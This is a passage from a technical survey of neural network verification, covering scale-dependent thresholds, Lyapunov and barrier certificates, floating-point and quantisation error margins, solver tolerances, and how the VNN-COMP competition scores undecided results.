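In the tanh example, multiplying both the network's output and the limit by ten does not change which inputs are safe. For c = 1.53, it raises m* from 0.0068 to 0.068. With τ = ε = 0.02, the original system produced a false alarm, but the rescaled one is certain to be proved safe with a large enough budget, because 0.068 exceeds τ + ε. A developer could therefore pass any fixed threshold by enlarging the last layer's weights, without making the network any safer.

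The problem disappears when f measures a physical quantity, such as metres between a vehicle and an obstacle, because the engineer can state τ in metres. For a classifier, the engineer can choose a distance d between inputs and derive τ from it. Suppose f changes by at most K per unit of input distance. If f(x) > Kd, then no input within distance d of x is misclassified. Setting τ = Kd ties the threshold to d even if the scores are rescaled, because multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies K by ten.

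*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) illustrates that a threshold without a unit can be a very weak requirement. It considers functions made of linear pieces that equal zero at a system's resting point and are positive everywhere else. The paper proves that if one such function exists, then for any chosen multiple of the distance from the resting point, there is another that grows at least as fast. On a bounded region, multiplying the first function by a large enough number produces the second.

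### When the margin is zero by construction

Some specifications have a margin of zero for every possible network, so any positive threshold rejects them all. The main example is the stability proof from control engineering. Its function V, a Lyapunov function, is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. If the state x changes at the rate dx/dt = F(x) and rests at x = 0, the margin is the rate at which V falls,

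f(x) = −∇V(x)·F(x),

where ∇V is the vector of slopes of V. At the resting point F is zero, so f is zero too.

The simplest case is dx/dt = −x with V = x², for which f(x) = 2x². V shows that the system is stable, but with τ = 0.02, every state with |x| ≤ 0.1 counts as a counterexample. The same problem arises with a δ-complete solver. If the user excludes only x = 0 and sets δ = 0.001, any other state within about 0.022 of it satisfies the weakened query 2x² ≤ 0.001.

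*LyZNet* (2024), which presents a tool for learning and verifying neural Lyapunov functions, notes that dReal returns a counterexample close to the origin for inequalities of this kind. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) also warns that such an inequality may not suit SMT solvers because both sides are zero at the origin.

One remedy is to weaken the condition slightly. In the α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues consider a system that moves in steps and require V to rise by less than a small tolerance at each step. This condition alone doesn't prove convergence, because with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, V could rise by almost 1 over a million steps.

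Their example program contains an extra term that makes a large difference. It verifies that V(next) − V + 0.1·V < 10⁻⁶, which means

V(next) < 0.9·V + 10⁻⁶.

If V starts at V₀ and the state stays in the verified region, V is below 0.9ᵗ·V₀ + 10⁻⁵ after t steps, so it eventually gets close to 10⁻⁵ or lower. The weakened condition still proves that the state comes near the resting point, but no longer proves that it gets there.

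### Excluding a ball

Another remedy is to leave out a small ball around the resting point and verify the strengthened condition on the rest of X. In the example with f(x) = 2x², excluding states with |x| < ρ gives a minimum margin of 2ρ². This is 0.02 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.0002 for ρ = 0.01, so a ball ten times smaller requires a threshold and tolerance a hundred times smaller.

The proof no longer covers what happens inside the ball, and this can affect the system's behaviour well outside it. Let V = x₁² + 100x₂² and exclude a ball of radius 0.1. A state could enter the ball at (0.1, 0), where V is 0.01, and leave it at (0, 0.1), where V is 1. V must fall outside the ball, but the state could still get close to (1, 0), where V is also 1. Excluding only the states within 0.1 of the origin therefore allows the system to move almost ten times that far away.

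A relaxed set of Lyapunov conditions deals with this by using two balls, an inner one of radius ρ and an outer one of radius R. It requires three things:

1. Outside the outer ball, V is at least some positive number α.
2. Inside the inner ball, V is at most some number β, which is smaller than α.
3. Outside the inner ball, V falls at a rate of at least some positive number γ.

These conditions guarantee that a trajectory starting in the inner ball never leaves the outer one. To escape, it would have to travel from the edge of the inner ball, where V ≤ β, to the edge of the outer ball, where V ≥ α. But V falls everywhere between the two edges, so it can't rise from β to α. The state may leave the inner ball, but it always returns, because V can't keep falling at the rate γ forever in a bounded space.

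For dx/dt = −x and V = x², an inner radius of 0.05 and an outer radius of 0.1 give β = 0.0025, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005. For the elongated V, an inner radius of 0.1 gives β = 1, so the outer radius must exceed 1. The second result is much weaker, but it accurately describes how far the state might move.

The conditions guarantee practical stability instead of convergence, so the system may oscillate forever near the resting point, but only within a distance R of it. Few engineers would object to this if R is a micrometre. Because γ and the difference between α and β are positive, the conditions leave room for small errors, so a δ-complete solver must confirm them once δ is small enough. dReal has confirmed them with an outer radius of only 10⁻¹² for the time-reversed Van der Pol system, a standard oscillator model.

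### Barriers

Barrier functions have a similar problem. A barrier function B is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If B is decreasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero, no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. But this condition applies only where B is exactly zero, and a solver with numerical errors cannot distinguish those states from ones where B is slightly positive.

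A stricter version moves the edge inwards from B = 0 to B = −s. Every starting state must have B ≤ −s, and B must fall at a rate of at least γ > 0 wherever B = −s. No trajectory can then cross the inner edge, so none can reach B = 0. A solver that weakens the equation B = −s checks the falling rate on a thin strip around the inner edge. The strip includes every state where the condition must hold, plus some where it need not, so this weakening can cause false alarms but no wrong proofs.

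Unlike the relaxed Lyapunov conditions, the stricter barrier preserves the full original guarantee that the system never becomes unsafe. Its only drawback is that it rejects some safe systems that operate between the two edges. Another version accepts more of these systems by letting B rise above −s for a limited time, provided that B stays below zero throughout and has fallen below its starting limit by the end. To check this, however, the solver has to compute the trajectories over that period.

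In computer-controlled systems, the proof must also carry over from one control cycle to the next. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) shows that one natural definition of robust safety doesn't guarantee this, and develops a definition that does. If an engineer supplies a condition that each cycle robustly preserves under the new definition, then a proof of safety for the whole run exists in dL, a logic for systems that combine discrete commands with continuous motion.

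### Excluding a level of V

The shape of the excluded region affects how much the proof guarantees. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a neural network controller together with a neural network Lyapunov function, V. Nothing forces V to be exactly zero at the resting point, so some violations near it are unavoidable. Earlier work excluded a rectangle, but this paper excludes all states with V ≤ a, for a small number a.

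They then verify that V falls wherever it lies between a and a larger number b, and that no trajectory with V ≤ b leaves X through its edge. A state that starts with V ≤ b is then guaranteed to reach the set V ≤ a in finite time and stay there, because leaving would require V to rise where it has been shown to fall. With the elongated V from above, excluding V ≤ 0.01 would keep the state within 0.1 of the origin once it enters that set.

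α,β-CROWN can adjust the numbers a and b during branch-and-bound. When it finds a counterexample, it raises a or lowers b just enough to exclude that counterexample. Its proofs for earlier pieces still hold because the new conditions cover fewer states.

On six test cases with two-dimensional states, Li and colleagues verified the conditions in 3 to 4 seconds each. dReal took 114 to 39,265 seconds, about 30 to 10,000 times as long. But verification time rises steeply with the number of dimensions. For a cart balancing a pole, a system with a four-dimensional state, α,β-CROWN took 76,443 seconds, about 21 hours, and dReal returned no result.

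For a drone moving in a vertical plane, with a six-dimensional state, the verifier could check only a very thin band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001, and this took 58 hours. The result proves that a drone that starts with V ≤ 0.2 stays in that set, but it doesn't prove that the drone settles into a hover. The evidence that it does settle is that a targeted search for violations and simulated flights found no failures.

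### Dividing out the zero

A better choice of margin can avoid the exclusion. In the simplest example, f(x) = 2x² and V(x) = x² both vanish at the origin, but their ratio is 2 everywhere else. If a verifier can bound this ratio near the origin, it has a positive margin to work with. The ratio also solves the problem of units, since multiplying V by ten multiplies f by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged.

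*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses a related idea for systems that are nearly linear close to their resting point, the origin. The nonlinear remainder of the dynamics is zero there, which causes the usual difficulty, so the method uses the mean value theorem to bound the remainder's slopes instead. If those slopes are small enough, the remainder grows too slowly to stop the Lyapunov function V from decreasing, and the proof covers the neighbourhood of the origin. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also analyses this neighbourhood separately, and checks the rest around sampled states.

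Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, extends this approach to systems whose behaviour near the origin isn't linear. He starts from a function V₀ that is already known to work for a simplified version of the dynamics, containing only the terms that dominate near the origin. He multiplies V₀ by a factor from a neural network N:

H(x) = V₀(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0)).

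The exponential is always positive and equals 1 at the origin, so H is zero only at the origin and behaves like V₀ near it, whatever the network's weights are.

The margin is the rate at which the logarithm of H falls, divided by a power of the distance from the origin. The power depends on the dynamics, and for nearly linear systems no division is necessary. For dx/dt = −x and H = x², this margin is 2 everywhere except at the origin. The verification then has two parts:

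1. In a small ball around the origin, Liu calculates how much the neglected terms and the network can change the margin. If this is less than the smallest margin of the simplified system, H falls everywhere in the ball except at the origin.
2. Outside the ball, a solver checks a strengthened specification. Wherever H lies below a chosen level, the margin must exceed a positive threshold. The solver also checks that H is above this level on the edge of the region.

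If both parts succeed, every trajectory that starts below the chosen level converges to the resting point itself. Excluding a ball around that point would have weakened this guarantee.

Liu tested the method on a model of two coupled electrical generators. dReal verified the conditions in 1,044.80 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN did so in 20.32 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. The second test was a two-dimensional system whose dominant terms are cubic, so methods based on a linear approximation don't apply. dReal took 346.19 seconds on this system and α,β-CROWN took 53.42 seconds. The hardware differed, so the times reflect the complete set-ups and not just the algorithms.

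The third system had ten dimensions, and Liu could only sample it. He drew about a million states. Roughly half lay below the chosen level, and the margin exceeded 0.01 at all of these. A further 262,144 states very close to the origin also passed, and none of the 262,144 states sampled on the edge of the region lay below the level. Liu stresses that this is numerical evidence and not a certificate.

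## Errors the margin has to absorb

A verifier proves a statement about the function f that the user gives it, but the deployed system often computes a slightly different function. Computers round the result of most operations, engineers compress weights to save memory, and some networks only approximate a physical process. A proof applies to the deployed system only if its margin is large enough to cover these differences.

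### Adding η to the threshold

Let f̂ be the margin of the system that runs. The error bound η is a number such that f̂(x) and f(x) differ by at most η for every x in X. Then

f̂(x) ≥ f(x) − η ≥ L − η,

so L > η proves that the deployed system is safe. Similarly, f(x̂) ≤ −η proves that it fails at x̂. If f(x̂) lies between −η and 0, the deployed system may still meet the specification there, and running it on x̂ settles the matter.

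The ordinary loop stops at the first positive L, so the user should run it on f − η and accept only proofs. Accepting tolerance-limited results as well requires a larger threshold. Such a result on f − τ guarantees that m* > τ − ε, so the deployed margin is above τ − ε − η everywhere. The rule τ ≥ ε therefore becomes

τ ≥ ε + η.

With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.00001, the threshold rises only from 0.001 to 0.00101, but that can change whether the user accepts the system. Suppose a run ends with L = 0.000004 and U = 0.001002. Under the old threshold, the result is undecided and the user accepts the system, although its deployed margin could be as low as −0.000006. Under the new threshold, the user rejects the system because U is below 0.00101.

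When η exceeds ε, it makes up most of the threshold. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, τ must be at least 0.051. A user who ignored η could accept a system with m* = 0.002 whose deployed margin falls to −0.048. Reducing ε to 0.000001 would lower the threshold only to 0.050001. False alarms also become more common, because a rejected system has an input with f(x̂) ≤ τ, where the deployed margin may be as high as τ + η = 0.101. Only a smaller η can reduce that maximum substantially.

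### Rounding inside the verifier

The verifier itself rounds its calculations, so the L it reports may be slightly above m*. If the user knows the most by which L can be too high, they can add that amount to η. Otherwise, the verifier needs arithmetic that never makes L too high.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to check whether 1 − (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) is positive. The true value is zero, so no proof exists. But the computer stores 1/3 as 0.333, gets 0.999 for the sum and 0.001 for the margin, and reports a proof. Outward-rounded interval arithmetic prevents this in three steps:

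1. Replace each number with an interval whose ends the computer can store. Here 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334].
2. After every operation, round the lower end down and the upper end up. The sum runs from 0.999 to 1.002, and the upper end rounds up to 1.01.
3. Use the less favourable end for the verdict. The margin lies between −0.01 and 0.001, so L = −0.01 and there is no proof.

More digits make the interval narrower, but at any precision it contains the true value.

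*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) uses this arithmetic in JET, a branch-and-prune solver that runs on graphics processors. JET prunes forwards from the inputs and backwards from the assumption that the specification fails, then tests the midpoint of each remaining box.

JET returns "sat" when a midpoint violates the specification and "unsat" when it has eliminated every box. It sets aside boxes that have shrunk to a width of 10⁻⁶, and if any of these remain at the end, it returns "unknown". This limit applies to the width of a box, not to U − L as in a tolerance-limited result, so "unknown" gives no bound on m*.

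Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine ReLU networks with one hidden layer, allowing five minutes for each. It made no mistakes but decided only two cases, both by finding a counterexample. Marabou, an established verifier without outward rounding, decided six, also without mistakes. JET's plain intervals are looser than the bounding lines other tools use. Tsao and Talbot name this as one likely reason for the timeouts, so the sound arithmetic may be only partly responsible for them.

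Two other tools gave false proofs in the same test. α,β-CROWN, with its attacks switched off, returned "unsat" for both networks on which JET had found counterexamples. The verifier PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a graphics processor. PyRAT rounds outward only on ordinary processors, because programs can't choose the rounding direction in its graphics software. With outward rounding on an ordinary processor, which is slower, it decided one case out of nine. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, but their test doesn't rule out other causes, such as programming errors. α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark without a wrong answer in the 2025 verification competition, where its attacks were switched on.

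### Solvers with tolerances of their own

Many verifiers pass part of their work to a linear or mixed-integer solver. A linear solver minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. A mixed-integer solver also handles variables that must be whole numbers, such as one for each ReLU that is 0 when the ReLU's input is negative and 1 when it is positive.

According to *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a manual page for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, a constraint counts as satisfied by default if a solution violates it by at most 10⁻⁶, and a number counts as whole if it is within 10⁻⁵ of an integer. Gurobi may therefore accept x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ together, although no x satisfies both.

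In a search for counterexamples, this kind of error causes false alarms, as the δ-weakening does. A false proof requires the opposite error, in which the solver misses a valid point or stops above the true minimum. An example in the manual shows how this might happen. Gurobi solved a test problem easily but reported "infeasible or unbounded" after a script rescaled the problem's variables by factors of up to 10⁸. Rescaling doesn't change whether a solution exists, but a verifier that treated this message as "no counterexample" would report a proof.

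Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* adds that the company can't provide a mathematical proof that a mixed-integer solution is truly optimal. If such a solver minimises f, the value it reports isn't a guaranteed lower bound on f.

The error in the margin can also exceed the solver's tolerances. In one of the manual's examples, the constraint x ≤ 10⁶·y is supposed to force x to zero when the switch y is off. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as zero, which allows x to reach 9.999. Encodings of ReLU often use such constraints, so a neuron that should be off could have a large output. Replacing the factor 10⁶ with 10³ reduces the possible error to about 0.01, so tight bounds on each neuron help here too, because they allow smaller factors.

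Tsao and Talbot also compared Gurobi with IBEX, a solver that uses outward rounding, on six equations in six unknown angles. Three of the angles in Gurobi's solution lay outside the intervals that IBEX computed. The discrepancies were at most about 3·10⁻¹⁴, far below Gurobi's tolerance. The test therefore shows that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it doesn't demonstrate a false verdict.

### The order of operations

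Even a verifier that calculates exactly can be wrong about the deployed network, because the network rounds its sums. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A neuron may add thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations, lists three causes of this variation: processors evaluating sums in a different order, software merging several operations into one, and changes in scheduling.

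In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed network can produce. Outward-rounded intervals always contain the exact result, and they also contain the deployed result if the verifier uses the same precision and order of additions as the deployed system. If the order differs, the deployed result can fall outside them.

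To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues prepared manipulated versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version works normally in some computing environments but contains hidden behaviour that a different precision or order of additions can trigger. The hidden behaviour cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. For one version, changing whether the same graphics processor handled one image or ten at a time was enough to switch the hidden behaviour on or off.

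Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. Every configuration certified at least some images for the precision-dependent version and for the hardest of the three order-dependent versions. All ten detected the problem in the easiest order-dependent version, and four detected it in the intermediate one. The problem never appeared in the hardest version in the eight environments the researchers tried, but some orders of addition would trigger it, so a practically sound verifier should still not certify that version.

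These networks were built to cause false proofs, so the results don't show how often such proofs occur by accident. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested for both accidental and deliberate cases, using a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly. On three normally trained image classifiers, his search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbouring image within the standard radius. Other searches found false certificates, but only for radii of about two millionths or less. When an adversary could choose the weights, he found false certificates at the standard radii for 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three classifiers.

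### Computing η for rounding

Murray's method calculates a bound on these errors. Suppose a neuron adds n products wᵢzᵢ, and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the usual 32-bit format. Apart from a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, the rounding error of the sum is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|).

For n = 1,000, the first factor is about 0.00006. If the absolute values of the products add up to 50, the error is at most 0.003, regardless of the order in which the products are added. Because the bound depends on these absolute values, it can be large even when positive and negative products almost cancel.

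Errors then pass through the layers as in the earlier chain of tanh neurons, except that each layer adds its own rounding error instead of δ. Murray also checks that no number becomes too large for the format, because the error formula would not apply then.

To certify a region of radius r around x₀, the method uses K, the earlier limit on how much f changes per unit of input distance. The deployed margin f̂ has no such limit, because rounding can make it jump between inputs that are very close together. The argument therefore switches to exact arithmetic and back:

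f̂(x) ≥ f(x) − η ≥ f(x₀) − Kr − η ≥ f̂(x₀) − Kr − 2η.

The system is safe throughout the region if the last expression is positive. The error appears twice because the certifier starts from f̂(x₀), the margin that the deployed network produces. Murray calculates a separate bound for each step, and the one at x₀ is smaller.

An engineer can tighten the bounds before deployment by also running the network at x₀ in 64-bit arithmetic, measuring the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results, and adding the small error bound of the 64-bit run to that difference. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier could certify on four networks. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the other three datasets contain images.

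| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Calculated rounding bound | Bound tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 200 times as large as the radius to be certified, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because a network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point on the characters.

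Accounting for the rounding bound lost no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in a 16-bit format the bound was so large that the certifier could not certify anything.

The method doesn't yet cover tanh or sigmoid, because computers round when they calculate these functions, whereas ReLU introduces no rounding. Murray expects that one more error term per layer would be enough to cover them. For example, if a maths library calculates tanh to within 10⁻⁷, each neuron's output gains an error of up to 10⁻⁷, which the following layers may magnify.

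### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores weights in a compact format with few possible values, and it can change the margin much more than ordinary rounding. In the earlier tanh example, the output tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(2x − 1) must stay below c. If the compact format stores the constants 1 and −1 as 1.01 and −1.01, each neuron's output changes by at most 0.01, because the slope of tanh is at most 1. The two changes add up to at most 0.02, so η = 0.02 is a valid error bound.

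For c = 1.60, one of the earlier runs gave L = 0.0686, which is more than η, so the quantised network is safe too. For c = 1.53, the original network meets the specification, but m* = 0.0068 is less than η, so the proof doesn't carry over to the quantised network. That network fails because its output at x = 0 is 2 tanh 1.01, or about 1.5315, which is more than c.

Verifying the quantised network directly is often simpler. Its weights are exact numbers, so the verifier can use them unchanged, and η only has to cover the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, allows quantisation with a bounded rounding error. It could therefore make practically sound verification possible.

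### A network in place of a physical model

Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate the equations of a physical system because the network is easier to analyse. They then verify the network, not the equations, so η must cover the difference between the two.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds. The method divides X into boxes and replaces the equations in each box with a linear approximation plus an interval that contains the approximation's error. Marabou then searches for inputs where the network could differ from the equations by more than the chosen bound. If an input it finds turns out to be spurious, the program splits the box.

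The certified distance applies to the network's outputs, so the engineer has to convert it into an error in the margin. In a stability proof, for example, suppose the network predicts each component of the system's motion to within 0.01, and the absolute slopes of the Lyapunov function V never add up to more than 4. The margin can then be wrong by at most 0.04, so η = 0.04. The error can grow when the network predicts many steps ahead, so Mathiesen and colleagues treat the error as a disturbance that may push the system in any direction at every moment. Whatever they prove for the network with this disturbance also holds for the original equations.

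Their method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for ten systems, including a seven-dimensional spacecraft model, in less than 95 seconds each. dReal did not finish within an hour on eight of the ten. On a water tank model, dReal took 459 seconds and their method took 0.56 seconds.

A network with a low average error can still have larger errors on some inputs, so the average can't replace a certified bound. One network predicted 50 steps of a system's motion with a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The method certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the region but found 29 inputs where the error exceeded 0.1. A proof that relied on η = 0.1 would hold only if the system stayed in the certified part of the region.

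Certification can also be slow. Mathiesen and colleagues compressed a network with 4.2 million parameters into one with about 67,000, and comparing the two using an error bound of 0.6 took more than 89 hours. That bound is useful only if the small network's margin is larger than 0.6.

All these certificates concern the distance to the equations, so an engineer needs a further allowance for any difference between the equations and the real machine. The calculations also depend on Marabou, which according to Murray assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could affect η.

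### Sound arithmetic or a larger margin

Sound arithmetic and a larger margin address different errors. Outward rounding makes L a valid lower bound for f, but it doesn't show how far f̂ is from f. An allowance of η covers that difference, but is of little use if L is wrong by an unknown amount. A full guarantee therefore needs a sound L that is larger than η.

Verifiers can account for rounding error in different ways, and the choice affects how much they can prove. GPUPoly, a verifier for graphics processors, adds an allowance for rounding at every step of its analysis. Murray instead subtracts his error bounds once, from the final margin. In his comparison, which used 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly's standard version proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks, even though it had the advantage of a smaller region around each input. Murray's method lost few certificates except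 on CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, so that the program needs no separate η. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 test cases. Most of the tools left the majority of cases undecided. With a model of the maths library CORE-MATH, ESBMC decided 131 cases, all correctly, and left 781 undecided. With a model of another library, MUSL, it gave three wrong answers. CBMC decided more cases with CORE-MATH, but 69 of its answers were wrong and 375 were correct.

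If the execution environment is unknown, η is hard to bound. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of additions with the lowest result is NP-hard, and they prove that sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it. Murray's formula covers every order, so it needs no search, but its bound is looser. The formula still requires a known number format and standard rounding, and his theory doesn't cover merged operations, specialised hardware routines or low-precision accelerators.

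Measurements can help when no formula applies, but they don't replace a proof. *TAO* combines guaranteed rounding bounds with thresholds based on errors observed for each type of operation. Rare errors can exceed an observed threshold, so such a threshold is not a strict η. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found false proofs in two verifiers and warned that users have few options for sound results, especially on accelerated hardware. Szász and colleagues likewise expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. An engineer who wants a guarantee may have to fix the hardware, software and precision in advance, and repeat the analysis when any of them changes.

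For a normally trained network in 32-bit arithmetic, a small reserve probably covers the rounding errors. If the weights come from someone the user doesn't trust, a reserve based on typical errors isn't enough, because an adversary can make the errors much larger without noticeably reducing the network's accuracy. A calculated η accounts for the actual weights. On Murray's three manipulated networks, the calculated bound was so large that his certifier issued no certificates at the standard radii.

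## How to report undecided results

A verifier may return only one word for each instance, and a paper may condense hundreds of these verdicts into a percentage. The meaning of both the verdict and the percentage depends on how people treat undecided cases. VNN-COMP, a competition where researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020, has published its rules for this.

The organisers run the tools on shared instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, give the points for each instance:

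- correct proof: 10
- correct counterexample: 10
- incorrect result: −150
- timeout, error or "unknown": 0

The 2025 and 2026 editions kept these values.

### What the scores reward

The large penalty discourages guessing but doesn't eliminate it. If a tool's answer is right with probability p, it earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p exceeds 93.75%. Suppose a tool has searched hard for a counterexample and found none, and its developers estimate a 97% probability that the specification holds. Claiming a proof then earns 5.2 points on average, while answering "unknown" earns none.

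In the results of the 2026 neural network verification competition, "unsat" doesn't always mean a proof. One competitor, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and answers "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" because the true range may be wider. The organisers accepted 204 of them. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

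False proofs can also go unnoticed. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if its counterexample is valid. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points. Some benchmarks reduce this risk because their authors know the answers in advance. One encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks.

The rules give developers no reason to add a gap test. A tool that stops at U − L ≤ ε earns no points, whereas one that keeps running may still complete the proof. The organisers haven't awarded points for speed since 2024, so stopping early has no advantage. Tools also earn nothing for reporting L and U.

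The totals also don't show how many instances remain undecided. On each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by those of the best tool, so an instance that no tool decides has no effect on any score. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Of the 3,373 instances, it decided 3,164 correctly and one incorrectly, and it received no points for the other 208.

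These zero-point results can have different causes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample, computes bounds without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective inputs because its sampling method can't handle more. Other tools may have run for the full time limit or come very close to a proof. A reader who sees only "unknown" can't tell whether m* is close to zero, whether more time would help, or whether the tool attempted a proof.

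### Replaying a counterexample

The organisers check a claimed violation by running the network on the submitted input. In 2024 some tools submitted no outputs, or outputs that differed from the organisers' own, so the organisers used only their own.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that rounding could make the same input produce different outputs on different hardware. A counterexample could be genuine on the tool's machine and fail on theirs, so they published two sets of results. One required an exact violation on replay, and the other allowed the counterexample to miss the constraints by up to 10⁻⁶.

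| Tool | Score, exact | Score, with 10⁻⁶ | Accepted proofs | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 1,493 → 1,493 | 0 → 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 1,382 → 1,370 | 5 → 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 1,074 → 1,072 | 0 → 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 → 908 | 2 → 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 → 728 | 0 → 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 → 810 | 0 → 0 |
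| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 → 740 | 55 → 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. Every tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained incorrect results, and its number of accepted counterexamples stayed the same. The tolerance seems to have mattered mainly where tools disagreed, because a near miss could now make a proof count as incorrect. α,β-CROWN's score rose although its counts didn't change, because scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark.

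Some of the rejected proofs may have been correct. If m* is 0.0000005, the specification holds, but an input with that margin still counts as a counterexample under the tolerance. SobolBox's "unsat" answers were never proofs, so its rejected answers could just as well have been wrong.

The penalty also appears to have a limit. SobolBox's 382 additional incorrect results should have lowered its score by 61,120 points before scaling, but its final score fell by only 64. The organisers apparently count a negative benchmark total as zero. If so, once a tool's total on a benchmark reaches zero, further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score.

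Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 because a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem itself, so that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The submitted input must now satisfy the specification's input conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network with fixed software versions on a processor and compare the outputs with the output conditions:

- If the outputs meet the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute another tool's proof.
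- If they miss by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool receives full points, but its counterexample can't refute a proof.

This is an improvement, because a tool no longer loses points when another tool reports a near miss. But contradictory answers can still both earn full points. If m* is 0.00005, one tool can prove the specification while another submits an input with a margin of 0.00005. A count of violations based on these results should therefore include only the exact ones. Whether 10⁻⁴ is a strict tolerance also depends on the scale of the network's scores.

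Fixed software makes the check repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very close to the boundary may still fail elsewhere. Kaulen and colleagues hope for research on counterexamples that work on any hardware. An input with a margin of at most −η meets that requirement if η covers the rounding differences.

The number of incorrect results also needs careful interpretation, because it includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results in 2026, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so some of the violations it reported may be real.

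### The question and the verdict

VNN-COMP uses the VNN-LIB format for specifications and the ONNX format for networks. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal definition, so tools accepted incompatible variants. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version with a formal grammar and a precise mathematical meaning. All regular-track benchmarks in the 2026 competition included specifications in version 2.0.

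A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, as queries to δ-complete solvers do. To verify f > 0, the user asks for an input with f ≤ 0, and to verify f ≥ 0, the user asks for an input with f < 0. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a grammar with both strict and non-strict comparisons, so the file can specify whether f = 0 counts as a failure.

Tools must distinguish strict from non-strict inequalities. Suppose m* = 0 and the query asks for f < 0, which has no solution. A tool that treats this as f ≤ 0 may report a violation that doesn't exist. If the query asks for f ≤ 0 and the tool treats it as f < 0, it may report a false proof. Agate's reader did not support strict inequalities at the time of the 2026 competition.

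Version 2.0 also requires the user to declare a number type for each input and output, such as 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and it supports real-number interpretations. This can change the status of a zero margin. With 32-bit inputs, X contains finitely many points, so in principle a program could test them all and settle even m* = 0, but it can't do this with real-number inputs. The declared type doesn't determine every rounding step, however, because ONNX still lacks a formal meaning. Roy and colleagues stress that users should record the versions of both formats, which users sometimes omit.

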